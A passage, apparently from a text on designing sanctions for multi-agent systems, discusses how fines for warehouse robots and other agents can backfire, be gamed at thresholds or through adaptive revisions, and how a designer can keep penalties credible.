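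If the fine had changed only the parents' payoffs, it could not have made lateness more attractive. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that it also changed what parents knew. Before the fine, parents were unsure what would happen if they were late. They may have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen, and they would still have known this after it was abolished. The study is small, and Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, set out to replicate it.

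A warehouse designer should suspect the same problem if makers pay their fines promptly but their robots keep breaking the rule. If the fine covers the harm and the designer is content with that, nothing is wrong. Otherwise, the designer should raise the fine until it deters, or add a sanction that money cannot settle, such as suspension. The notice should also explain that paying does not make the violation acceptable. Since abolishing a fine may not restore the earlier behaviour, trying a new one on a few agents first is safer.

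Agents may also stay just below a threshold. If the fine for keeping a tool starts at 60 minutes, many robots may return theirs after 58, when most of the harm from the delay has already occurred. The designer can charge for every minute or set the limit at random for each visit. A threshold for the whole population has a similar weakness. Under Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's rule, a company with 900 of the 10,000 agents could break an obligation at every step, and the fine would still decrease if everybody else complied. Counting violations separately for each owner would reveal this.

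A fall in violations can mean that honest agents are leaving, so the designer should track violations per visit and how many makers with clean records stop coming. If honest makers are leaving because they cannot afford the deposit, the designer can lower the fine and inspect more often. If they are leaving because of mistaken fines, the designer should first improve its inspections.

Agents can also shift to harmful conduct that nobody monitors. Robots might return every tool but leave the batteries empty. Recorded violations then fall, while other robots fail at their tasks as often as before. Dell'Anna and colleagues conclude that when agents mostly obey helpful norms but the system still misses its goals, the design probably omits something. A higher fine for keeping tools would not help and could give robots more reason to save time in other ways. The designer has to find out what is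 causing the harm, for example by inspecting a few returned tools at random, and then change the norm.

Finally, agents may misbehave early to influence the next revision. Under the adaptive rule, a rich company with enough agents to exceed the tolerated number could raise a fine from 0 to 5 in 50 steps. Any agent with a risk tolerance below one third would then refuse to sign, and the fine would take about 500 steps to fall back to 0. The company would pay fines during those 50 steps but could face fewer competitors for much longer. On the ring road, the owner of many cars could make them drive badly whenever they obeyed the speed limit. The Bayesian network might then learn that obeying the limit causes traffic jams, and the designer would lower the sanction.

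One sign of such manipulation is that a few owners' agents change their behaviour sharply right after each revision. The designer can limit how much any one owner's agents count towards a revision, use data from a longer period, and avoid announcing which days it will evaluate. It can also vary the sanction slightly between randomly chosen groups of agents, which makes it easier to tell a real response to the sanction from behaviour staged to influence the next revision.

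### Keeping the threat credible

Every revision gives makers a reason to hope that the designer will relent. Suppose the fine is 25, the designer detects half of all violations, and makers gain 10 from each violation. The expected fine of 12.5 exceeds the gain, so it should deter them. But if makers see a 30 percent chance that the designer will lower the fine to 5 before collecting it, they expect to pay only 0.5 × (0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 5) = 9.5, so they break the rule. They may even do so in large numbers to make the fine look useless.

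The designer can prevent this by applying a revised fine only to violations committed after the revision. It can also commit to a revision rule instead of a fixed fine by publishing in advance what evidence will change the fine and by how much.

But a published rule is easier to manipulate, because makers that know the formula and the evaluation dates can calculate when a violation will not count. The designer could publish the formula and the largest change it allows, but choose the evaluation days by a random draw that makers can verify afterwards.
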